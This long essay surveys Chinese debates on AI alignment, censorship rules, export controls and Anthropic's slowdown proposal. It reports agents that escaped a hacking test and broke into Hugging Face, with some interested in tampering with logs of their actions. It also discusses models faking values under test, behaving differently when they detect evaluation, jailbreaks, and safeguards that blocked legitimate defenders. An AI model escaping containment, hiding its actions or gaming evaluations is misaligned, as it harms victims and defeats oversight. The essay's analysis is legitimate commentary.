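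The reader has a point. Even if a worldwide assembly agreed on how AI systems should behave, engineers would still need a way to make the systems behave like that, and finding one is alignment work. Deliberation could replace the way companies choose values, but not this technical work. Hundreds of millions of users also couldn't all take part in person. They would need representatives to write on their behalf, who would still be ghostwriters in Wang's sense, although elected ones. His proposals about naming drafters and publishing budgets avoid both problems, and a company could adopt them without agreeing that alignment is a pseudo-concept.

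Wang's historical argument is weaker. He treats the fate of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company announced in July 2023 and disbanded in May 2024, as a sign that the concept itself may be unsound. But he also quotes Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, who said on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was complaining that the company had neglected safety, which doesn't show that the team's goal was impossible.

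### Humans as the wrong model

Wang doubts that anyone can say what human values are, while Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks that an AI system might learn them too well. Zhao is best known for his theory of *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), a political order for the whole world. In a June 2025 talk at Tsinghua University, he warned that aligning AI with human nature and values risks "human species suicide". The news site The Paper published the talk that July, and the social media user nfultz (2026) quoted the passage in English.

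Zhao argues that humans are selfish, greedy and cruel, and that almost every religion demands that they restrain their desires. An AI system that imitates humans may become dangerous for the same reasons they are. AI has no selfish genes, so Zhao thinks that, left alone, it is closer than humans are to the legendary being whose nature is fundamentally good.

This objection applies to all human values, including Chinese ones. If human nature is the problem, a system that follows Confucian or socialist values is no safer than one that follows Californian ones. Zhao also treated superintelligence as a threat to human existence in an earlier essay, which Ding summarised in *The Bostrom of China?* (Nick Bostrom is the philosopher who did much to popularise that worry in English.) Zhao's conditions for safety included enough energy that people and machines would never have to compete for it, and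 a kind of bomb inside each AI system that would destroy the system if it tried to change its own programming. He also wanted a new world politics on the *tianxia* model. People could agree to install the bomb, a crude form of control, without agreeing on any ethical question.

The later argument's weak point is that it equates what people do with what they value. Greedy people can admire generosity, and the religions Zhao mentions show that people hold values that go against their own impulses. An AI system aligned with those values would learn the restraint too. His warning has more force against systems that infer what people want from their behavior. Even then, giving up on alignment wouldn't produce the innocent machine he describes, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before anyone tries to align them, which exposes them to human greed and cruelty. A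 reader who replied to nfultz disliked the argument because it came too close to saying people deserve to lose power.

*Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (Sun and Wang, 2026) makes the fullest academic case that influence can go in the wrong direction. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue work on ethics at Southeast University in Nanjing and published the paper in a Chinese journal of the philosophy of science. Following Bostrom, they distinguish two approaches to value alignment. Designers can write values directly into a system, or let it infer them from human behaviour and culture.

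Sun and Wang think that direct coding fails because moral practice differs between countries and ethnic groups, and they warn that insisting on uniform values can only lead to "value hegemony". Their example is Google's Gemini, whose image generator refused to produce pictures of white people even when users explicitly asked for them. A Zhihu user could easily cite this as an example of baizuo thinking, but Sun and Wang discuss it only as an error that comes from oversimplifying ethics. They expect the second route, which uses RLHF and similar methods, to fail as well. These methods reward a system for getting closer to a goal that someone has already set, and they argue that a system can't learn a new understanding of values that way.

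What they fear most is "reverse value alignment", in which people begin to adjust their values to AI. They describe it in three stages:

- In "value deception", a system gives convincing answers in tests without having the values it appears to have. Companies sell it as ethical, and users who can't see inside it accept the claim.
- In the "transfer of sovereignty", people come to rely on AI for moral guidance. They also start to phrase their questions, and then their thoughts, in the way that suits the machine.
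- In "reverse colonisation", society prefers whatever resembles the way AI thinks and neglects whatever a computer can't calculate.

The AI system doesn't have to intend any of this. Sun and Wang compare the process to Hegel's account of the master and the slave, in which the master keeps his title but comes to depend on the slave's work. They use the language of colonialism, as many Chinese nationalists do, but in their account all of humanity is colonised, and China has no special grievance.

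As a remedy, Sun and Wang propose thinking of humans and AI as two subjects in balance instead of a master and a tool. This builds on Xia's earlier proposal, in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, to replace value alignment with a "value symbiosis" based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Sun and Wang would also give AI systems robot bodies, so that they could learn values from experience as people do. The systems would have deliberately limited lifespans, with performance declining over time until they stopped working, and designers would cap their computing power, data and influence on society. Sun and Wang say that AI's equal standing would exist only as an idea.

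Sun and Wang admit that reverse alignment is still hard to see, and most of their evidence for the later stages is philosophical. *The Message Hidden Within the Pattern* gives a more modest account of a "reverse alignment problem", which is easier to test because it doesn't treat AI as a subject. It relies on "value capture", in which a system reduces a rich human value to a simple measure and people adopt the measure as their own. If a program marks students' essays, for example, the students may come to think that good writing is whatever the program scores highly. Researchers could check for this by comparing students who use such programs with students who don't. If they found it, the values that students absorbed would depend on who had built the program, and a Chinese company could have this effect as easily as an American one.

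In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The philosophical challenge that the alignment problem poses to DeepSeek"), Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, applies the question of whose values AI should follow to a Chinese model. He points out that different groups disagree about values, so there is no single "human behaviour" for a machine to match. He wants AI systems to protect harmless preconceptions, which reflect cultural diversity, and to filter out harmful prejudices, which he defines as preconceptions that someone clings to despite obvious counterexamples. His criticism, which would apply equally to ChatGPT, is that large language models such as DeepSeek can't tell the two apart, because they are built to match outward behaviour and the difference depends on how a mind handles evidence.

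### Aligning with intentions and aligning with values

These arguments are much weaker against alignment in the narrow sense. A programmer who wants a program to pass its tests doesn't want the tests deleted, and Berlin's philosophy and the differences between Chinese and American morality don't make that harder to understand.

Daniel Bashir summarises the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were better informed, their interests or well-being, and values. A system can follow instructions and intentions without any theory of what is good for people. The disagreement starts when a system has to serve someone's well-being, because that requires such a theory, and people in Beijing and Boston may not share one.

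Chinese alignment researchers work on both kinds of target. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Peking University, defines alignment as making AI behave in line with human intentions and values. It names four goals: robustness (the system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (people can understand it), controllability (people can control it) and ethicality (it respects moral norms). Only ethicality requires deciding whose values to follow, so a researcher could agree with all of Wang's essay and still work on the other three.

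Intentions are not completely neutral, however. An AI product usually has a developer, a business that pays for it and a user, and somebody has to decide whose intention counts when they disagree. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent and the system refuses, it is following someone else's intention. Hardly anyone in China or America would object to that refusal, but many more would object if the question were about Taiwan or abortion, and Wang's complaint about ghostwriters is strong on such subjects.

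A common reply is that people with different values can still share some principles. *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*, an anonymous Chinese practitioner's response to the philosopher Liu Yongmou, gives one version. Liu had argued, among other things, that human values vary and keep changing, and that different AI systems may need different targets, so an AI system for pet dogs should align with dogs. The post's reply is that alignment looks for general principles that most people accept, and that designers can let a system adapt to different cultures within them. GPT-4 wrote this part of the post, and the practitioner thought it had done a better job than the human. An American company's model is not a neutral source on alignment, but the argument is sound for principles that most people share, such as not helping anyone make nerve agents. It doesn't settle what a model should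 say about contested subjects such as Taiwan.

The practitioner agrees with Liu that humans must make the rules for AI, but expects the rule-makers to cause trouble long before the machines do. The practitioner also warns that owners can slip their agenda into a chatbot that seems moral and universal more easily than into a news feed, because users ask the chatbot questions and take it for an independent source. With a sarcastic "Awesome!", the post adds that OpenAI and Google block users in China, which gives Chinese companies an opportunity to develop models with socialist morality and values.

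### The values that Chinese models must uphold

Bashir reports that Gabriel thinks AI can only align with beliefs about value, and that a community's moral beliefs are a good target. A Chinese official could agree and say that China already does this. Since August 2023, rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, have required AI-generated content to reflect the core socialist values. The twelve values include prosperity, democracy, freedom, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. An American company could include many of these words in its own principles, but in China the Communist Party decides what they mean.

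According to *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper by two researchers in Munich, the rules ban content that threatens national unity, social stability or the authority of the government, and content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the nation's image. A company therefore has to find out how its model answers political questions and change the answers that break the rules.

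According to 2024 press reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, the regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline to answer. About half of these prompts are about political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Companies can intervene at three points, and Ball and Hackemann give Chinese examples of each. Before training, engineers can remove problematic material from the training text, partly with lists of banned keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, has built a "mainstream values corpus" of text that the leadership considers safe for training. Controlling the training text is expensive but effective, because a model can't normally repeat a fact that the text didn't contain. After the main training, companies can teach the model to refuse certain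 questions or follow written guidelines, with the same methods that American companies use. This costs less, but skilled users can sometimes get round it. Finally, a filter can check answers as they come out. *Financial Times* journalists watched Yi-large, a Chinese model, produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

The Chinese government has chosen the values, made them compulsory and told companies to test for them, so it doesn't regard value alignment as just a Western preoccupation. Wang doesn't mention these rules in his essay, although they apply to the industry that employs him. Criticising American AI companies is probably as safe in China as mocking the baizuo. The Chinese rules would only partly pass Wang's own test for documents about values. Everyone knows who issued them, which Wang thinks isn't true of the American companies' lists, but the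 public had no vote on the values and can't openly dispute the Party's reading of them.

The rules also limit how far American companies can impose their values on people in mainland China, where the leading Western chatbots are not available. The complaint applies better to countries that use American models and have no strong ones of their own. Critics there have developed it in terms of decolonisation.

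### How the models answer political questions

The rules visibly affect how models answer. The published tests that Ball and Hackemann review found that DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot systematically refuse to discuss some politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. They repeat and amplify the Party's positions on others, including Taiwan and relations with the United States. This may matter more than the refusals, because users who get a refusal can at least see that something is missing.

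Researchers have found that Western models also give censored answers when people question them in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Ball and Hackemann attribute this to the training text. Decades of censorship have shaped what people can publish in that script, so a model trained on it reproduces the omissions, even if its developers never intended to censor anything. A Chinese speaker who uses an American chatbot may therefore get answers closer to Beijing's view than an English speaker would. This complicates the claim that American companies simply export American values, because a model's values depend partly on the language of the conversation, and governments can influence models built abroad by controlling what people write.

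Owners of American models have also made political changes to them, and it is becoming harder to say which Western values these models impose, if they impose any. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's model, Grok, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Grok's tone soon shifted, apparently because of a change to its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. One new instruction was to be more "politically incorrect", and the updates also led Grok to praise Hitler. The Trump administration has pressed companies to remove instructions about diversity and inclusion as part of its campaign against "woke AI".

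This evidence is good enough to show that Chinese models follow the state on particular subjects, but not to measure how far apart Chinese and American models are overall or to rank every model by how much it censors. Ball and Hackemann complain that existing censorship tests are narrow and tend to cover Chinese topics or historical figures. Tests of political bias usually place models on a left-to-right scale within one country, and left and right mean different things in China. A test that counts refusals on topics sensitive in China will make Chinese models look worse, while one built around topics sensitive in America could find more refusals from American models.

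### Alignment as censorship

Some critics conclude that alignment and censorship are the same thing. Mona Wang, who studies digital surveillance, and Kerem Göksel, a language-model engineer in California, wrote *AI Alignment Is Censorship* soon after DeepSeek's refusals became famous outside China. They define censorship as any intentional suppression of content in an information system by states or companies, and argue that all alignment fits this definition. DeepSeek avoids discussing Tiananmen, and before the 2024 American election OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse general questions about voting procedures. The techniques are the same, and Wang and Göksel think the word "alignment" only makes them sound harmless.

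Wang and Göksel accept that censorship, as they broadly define it, isn't always wrong. But their definition doesn't distinguish hiding a massacre from withholding a bomb recipe, which is the distinction that matters most in practice. It also doesn't cover all of alignment. A company that stops its coding assistant from deleting a customer's files has aligned it without suppressing any information. The comparison with censorship works best for chatbots that answer questions from the public. Wang and Göksel are right, though, that people who study AI risk usually worry more about powerful models or malicious users than about the companies and governments that control the models.

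Ball and Hackemann argue more carefully that alignment methods are dual-use, like nuclear physics, which led to both power stations and bombs. A method that makes a model refuse more reliably works just as well for a censor as for someone trying to prevent terrorism. Better defences against "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to break its rules, also make it harder for a Chinese user to get a straight answer about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

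Ball and Hackemann propose two tests to separate misuse of alignment from ordinary safety work. Applying alignment is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decision. Many defenders of the Chinese system regard these human rights standards as Western too. Ball and Hackemann answer that virtually all states have formally committed themselves to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That is a fair answer to a government, but it would not satisfy a philosopher who shares Wang Huanchao's doubts about universal values.

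Ball and Hackemann also discuss two opposing replies to their warning. A libertarian might want alignment research to stop and value jailbreaks as a kind of "freedom insurance", much as people in repressive countries value software that gets round internet blocks. They reject this because models without safeguards would help criminals and could harm vulnerable users, and because the danger grows as AI systems act with less supervision. Others might say that the warning is exaggerated, since a government can ban foreign models, as China does, and courts protect free speech in democracies. But a ban doesn't control what domestic models say, so a censor still needs to align those. Courts also offer little protection against private owners, who may even have a constitutional right in the United States to slant their own models.

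Their main remedies are independent tests that reveal what a model suppresses and a wide choice of competing models, because they think no single model will ever be neutral. Unlike Wang Huanchao's deliberation, a choice of models wouldn't require people who disagree about values to reach a common position, since they could use different systems. More choice would do little for users in mainland China unless the government changed its policy, because every public chatbot there has to uphold the same list.

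## The view that AI safety serves American interests

The leading American AI companies refuse to serve people in mainland China, whose government also limits which models they can use. Some of the executives who warn most about AI also want the US government to stop China from getting advanced chips. Many Chinese critics therefore suspect that AI safety is a way for a rival country and its companies to stay ahead.

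The view that AI safety serves American interests is close to the reverse of the baizuo charge. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development on 12 September 2026. The next day the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper run by the Communist Party, replied with an editorial, accusing the American "tech right" in its headline of unfolding a "Cold War playbook". A critic who holds this view can admire compassion and share progressive values but still object to AI safety because of who gains from it.

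### Chip controls and closed services

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024. The best-known call for restraint, the open letter asking for a six-month pause, appeared in March 2023, five months after the first restrictions. To a Chinese observer, Americans had first cut off much of China's computing power and then proposed that everyone stop for half a year. Lao Mein, who wrote that spring that China would not accept second place, expected Chinese officials to notice this sequence.

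The dates also count against the idea that Americans invented AI safety to justify the controls. The Commerce Department acted before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it cited China's military and human rights record, not loss of control. Safety could still have become a useful extra argument later. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University makes this more careful accusation in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), arguing that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" now also work as industrial policy because they protect selected firms, control who can enter a market and give export controls "a respectable name".

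American companies added restrictions of their own. OpenAI had never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, but developers there could often reach its models through its API, the connection that lets other software use them. In June 2024 it told them it would block their access from 9 July. Anthropic went further on 5 September 2025, when it barred any company more than 50 per cent owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever the company operated. The rule also covered, for example, a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Beijing could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services.

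The rule was only partly effective. According to Perfil's *China fija condiciones para negociar sobre IA con EE.UU* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Spanish, it doesn't seem to have stopped Chinese companies from using Anthropic's products. Bloomberg's sources also said Chinese officials were increasingly worried that Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, could be used as a weapon against China. The officials wondered why Anthropic would not let China use such systems for ordinary purposes.

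Dong's main example is Mythos, a model Anthropic first gave to selected institutions in April 2026, widening access after it added safeguards. Dong objects that American institutions largely wrote the standards for judging such a model, that outsiders can't easily tell who carried out the assessment, and that access depends more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. The last objection is the most useful because it suggests a way to tell safety from rivalry. If danger were the only concern, a careful Chinese hospital would have a better claim to access than a careless American company, but a nationality rule excludes the hospital. Anthropic could answer that it can't check what a Chinese customer does once the state gets involved. Its reason would then be distrust of a government, which Dong says the technical language conceals.

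### Amodei's plan for a slowdown

Amodei had argued for export controls long before he proposed a slowdown. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that they would help decide whether only the United States and its allies had the most powerful AI, or China had it too. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he again opposed selling chips and chip-making tools to China.

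In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper that put more weight on safety. According to a summary on the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic complained that only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and that none had disclosed tests of whether their models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cited a US government centre's finding that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic was especially worried about open weights, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), anybody can run the model and strip out its safeguards.

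That is a real danger, but open weights are also how several Chinese companies compete with Anthropic. The bank JPMorgan judged that Chinese open models released in summer 2026 were close to the best American ones, and were free to download and much cheaper to run. Liu Shaoshan, a director at an AI institute in Shenzhen, suggested that competition from these models may explain Amodei's demands, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026). A ban on open weights would make some misuse harder and also remove some of Anthropic's cheapest rivals, so it would be hard to tell from Anthropic's support for a ban which result it wanted more.

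Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the connection between safety and the American lead explicit. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had begun to help build its own successors, and to spend the extra time on making them safe. His plan had three steps:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like that of employees.
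- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with ways of checking that everyone complied.

If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, China might overtake them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, and an end to unauthorised distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. He argued that these protections would let companies slow down without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead.

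The reasoning is consistent, since a country that is far enough ahead can slow down without losing its lead. But China would have to accept a weaker position so that Americans feel secure enough to be careful. The Global Times editorial *Targeting China's AI* (2026) described the plan as choking off China first, widening the gap and only then offering conditional negotiations. The description is hostile but close to what Amodei proposed, although he wrote that his three steps did not have to happen strictly in order.

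### The response in China

Official replies were milder than the editorial. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry had been responding to a separate American accusation that Chinese developers were maliciously distilling American models. It called the claim groundless, said that many AI companies used distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Western readers sometimes confuse these sources. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), the commentator Alberto attributed the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping, although it came from the *Global Times*.

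Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article the same weekend that made a similar complaint without naming the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) reports that he accused "certain countries" of using national security to justify blacklisting companies, monopolising industry standards and restricting other countries' access to technology. He also warned that foreign AI could find weaknesses in China's computer systems on a large scale. He clearly considers the danger real, and thinks that Americans have the dangerous systems and are denying them to others.

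The angriest responses came from people who build AI. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a viral personal blog post that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for a tiny minority and leave everyone else with weak versions. ChinaTalk found that readers' comments were overwhelmingly supportive. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others thought Amodei's talk of major risks was alarmist.

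Liu takes advanced AI seriously. He expected it to match his own specialist programming within a year, and said he kept working because other companies would build it even if he stopped. American researchers often justify their work the same way. Distrust of Anthropic was one of his reasons for joining the race, which is a problem for anyone who hoped Anthropic's warnings would slow it.

This contrasts sharply with the sympathetic coverage of *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI Frontiers found on WeChat in January 2026. Opinion may have hardened by September. But technology writers summarising an essay and readers cheering an angry blog post are different groups, so the contrast can't show how far Chinese opinion as a whole moved.

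### Safety as marketing

Other Chinese critics think that Anthropic's safety talk serves the company more than the United States. Like the critics of "doom marketing", analysts at Fudan University's centre for AI governance think that Anthropic is addressing investors, but they focus on regulation. They noted that Amodei described catastrophic risks, proposed compulsory audits with government backing and listed the state laws that Anthropic had supported. They concluded that he was showing investors the company's "early compliance advantages". A company that has already paid for audits loses less from a law that requires them than a rival that hasn't.

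The same centre treats Anthropic's limits on military use as part of the company's brand. Anthropic said that nobody may use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and it later fell out with the US government over these limits. According to Fudan University, the company repeated these "red lines" until they became recognisable signs of a responsible firm. The first offers Chinese readers little comfort because it protects only Americans.

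Wang, the Tencent researcher who called alignment a pseudo-concept, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Investors valued the company at $32 billion before it had released a product. The word "safe" evidently didn't prevent it from raising money, but we can't tell from the valuation alone how much the name mattered, because investors were also paying for Sutskever, one of the world's best-known AI researchers.

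*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the *Global Times* on 16 September, combined the commercial and national accusations. It quoted Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade, who called the slowdown a "packaged narrative for capital" and thought it gave AI companies a face-saving excuse for huge investments that had not produced an overwhelming lead. Another expert, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

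Events could prove Ma's prediction wrong, which makes it more useful than the article's main argument. President Trump had rejected the slowdown as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead, and the House speaker had ruled out a moratorium for the same reason. Qi's experts said that both supporters and opponents of a slowdown wanted to contain China. If both positions are evidence of containment, no American position could count against the argument.

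Some of the commercial criticism is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a national plan. Anthropic gave up customers when it barred Chinese-owned companies, which is not an obvious way to profit from fear of its product. American companies also disagree about what should happen to Chinese AI. In July 2026 almost 200 Silicon Valley companies asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open models, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Americans had nothing to fear from them. These companies have their own interests, since start-ups benefit from cheap models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

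### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Chinese state media paid most attention to how Hugging Face analysed the attack. The company first tried leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu.

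A commentary in the Chinese-language *Global Times* on 22 July, quoted in SBS's *중국 AI가 실리콘밸리 지켰다* ("Chinese AI defended Silicon Valley", 2026), treated the incident as ironic. It compared the incident to *The Terminator* and argued that Americans who build high walls against others will damage their own competitiveness. The next day, *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted a Chinese strategy expert, Chen Jing, on the irony of America's "national security guardrails". He said that filters meant to stop misuse had shut out the people who needed to examine a real attack, and that openness would make everyone safer.

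Chen Jing has found a real drawback of strict safeguards. But a model that helps anyone who supplies details of an attack will also help attackers, which is why Anthropic complains about the DeepSeek model that complied with so many malicious requests. The incident shows that American companies need a better way to recognise legitimate defenders, though it doesn't show that there would be fewer attacks if models were unrestricted.

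State media also exaggerated how much the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had helped. The news agency Xinhua wrote that the model had "saved the day", and a Hugging Face manager did say that it had helped the company contain the attack quickly. But the American podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the investigators' reports closely, found no evidence that open models had provided much defence during the attack. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* (2026) concludes that Hugging Face mostly used GLM-5.2 to investigate afterwards.

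Some of the coverage was neutral rather than nationalist. In late August, *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry, published a technical account that drew on the investigations. It asked how to detect such behaviour and stop agents from making it worse by working together. ChinaTalk warns against assuming that Beijing ordered every patriotic headline, because Chinese editors know that nationalism attracts readers.

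The harshest state commentary came on 30 August from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) asked how a company convinced that it was saving humanity had become synonymous with "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". It contrasted Amodei's vision of curing diseases and ending poverty with Anthropic's plan to tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. It also cited an accusation by China's industry ministry that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had sent users' locations and identity details abroad without their consent. Bloomberg reported that the account accused America of trying to turn its own "safety limits" into global rules.

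A second attack in September, reported by Taiwan's *United Daily News*, was that using Anthropic's products meant giving data to America. The account cited July job advertisements in which Anthropic preferred candidates with Mandarin or Russian, intelligence experience and top-secret clearance. It also cited a letter in which the company told the US Senate that it had analysed 28.8 million exchanges for signs of distillation. Anthropic needs investigators to find people who misuse its models, so neither fact proves that it spies for Washington. But when Anthropic shows American politicians that it is vigilant, it also gives Chinese readers evidence that it examines Chinese users' conversations and reports on them to a rival government.

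These attacks rely on the word anquan (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". When Anthropic warns about the dangers of AI systems, Yuyuan Tantian responds that Anthropic is itself a security threat. This doesn't address the warning about loss of control, but it gives Chinese companies a practical reason to avoid Anthropic.

### Whether the motive discredits the warning

Amodei can have an interest in warning about AI and still be right, so it is sensible to look for evidence from others that doesn't depend on his honesty. The Hugging Face attack had a victim, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of it. Dong also mentions a British government institute, which reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models in controlled tests.

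Dong accepts that advanced models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks. Even the *Global Times* editorial calls runaway technology a challenge for all humanity and argues that excluding China would make loss of control more likely. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to respond to these risks and who should decide.

Some Western critics share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf nevertheless agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A company's conflict of interest is a better reason to have someone else make the rules than to ignore its warning. The *Global Times* has quoted Western critics of Amodei to support the suspicion, which shows that it has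 spread but adds no new evidence of his motives.

According to Zilan Qian, Wang's translator, Chinese state media treated safety commitments as a way to make money in their commentary on the Hugging Face incident. But Qian also notes that people everywhere can now interpret anything an AI company says, including a warning, as promotion, however far-fetched the connection. If the company stayed silent instead, it would seem to be covering something up.

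A ChinaTalk writer thinks Chinese analysts underestimate how sincere many Americans are. At a machine-learning conference, the writer told a Chinese acquaintance that Amodei prefers democracy and expects AI to bring immense national power, and therefore wants democracies to lead. The acquaintance found this too simple to believe. The writer says analysts in Beijing tend to study balance sheets and look for a coordinated plot, so they miss the convictions and disagreements behind American policy.

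Proof of Amodei's sincerity would not reassure Beijing, however. A businessman who exaggerated the danger for profit might drop his demands in return for access to the Chinese market, but someone who believes that a Chinese lead would endanger the world has no reason to make that deal. Even if everyone in AI safety is honest, the complaint about national interest still applies, while the accusation of marketing does not.

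### What would count as good faith

A company can show that it believes its own warnings by making sacrifices to act on them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei claimed that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

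The outside evaluators are better evidence because Anthropic committed to them without waiting for its rivals, and they had started work by November. OpenAI also promised to let in evaluators, which is some evidence against Ma's view that companies only want to restrain others, though accepting inspection is not the same as slowing down. The arrangement also partly meets a demand from Yuyuan Tantian, which wanted proof before official talks that American companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules as everyone else. But it is voluntary, and METR, the evaluator that Amodei named as an example, is American, so a Chinese official would have to trust one American organisation's report on another.

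OpenAI, METR and Redwood also published Chinese translations of their reports on the Hugging Face attack. The translations took little effort, but they gave Chinese researchers the details of an American failure, including the finding that at least a fifth of the agents had been interested in tampering with records of their actions. Containment does not easily explain why they would share information that helps a rival avoid the same accident.

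Evidence that safety rules apply to China and America alike is much scarcer. Yuyuan Tantian wanted all parties to jointly draw the line between real security threats and ordinary technological competition. Dong suggests how they might do this without trusting each other first. Before a model's release, independent testers would check its most dangerous abilities, using tests that others could repeat. After release, tamper-evident records would show what the model had done, and cryptography would let outsiders confirm this without seeing its weights. Dong admits that politics would still influence where the limits were set, and that checking would have to continue after release because models may behave differently when they detect a test.

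Such a system would also test China's claims of openness, because its companies would have to accept the same inspections and publish evaluations, which Anthropic says most of them have not done. In return, China would presumably want a model's safety record to affect what its developer could buy or use. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's computing power. Amodei's answer in November was to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

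## The view that AI safety is China's own concern

On 14 September 2026, the day after the *Global Times* attacked Dario Amodei's plan for a slowdown, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework observes in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people need to watch whether it will outrun their ability to foresee and control it. Amodei had given a similar reason for slowing down two days earlier.

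Chinese officials usually express this worry by saying that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". Xi Jinping asked for AI with these qualities at an October 2018 study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body. CAICT and JD Explore Academy's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites that session in its preface. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry used the same words in September 2026, when reporters asked him about the warnings of American AI researchers.

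Two of these words also have meanings unrelated to rogue machines. Anquan, the word for "safe", appears twice on the cover of TC260's framework, and the official English version translates it as "safety" in the document's title and as "security" in the committee's name. "Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) can mean that people are able to stop a machine, but it is also half of the stock phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), which means that China controls a technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Officials also tend to pair anquan with development (发展, *fazhan*), by which they mainly mean economic growth.

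### Warnings from Chinese scientists

Chinese specialists were reading Western writing on AI risk well before ChatGPT. A state think tank's 2018 white paper on AI security, translated by DigiChina, mentions Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the Asilomar Principles, a 2017 list of guidelines that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk supported. The think tank used anquan for both technical weaknesses, such as algorithms that nobody can explain, and malicious uses that threaten society. That year, the computer scientists Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun used the China Computer Federation's magazine to debate artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what a human mind can.

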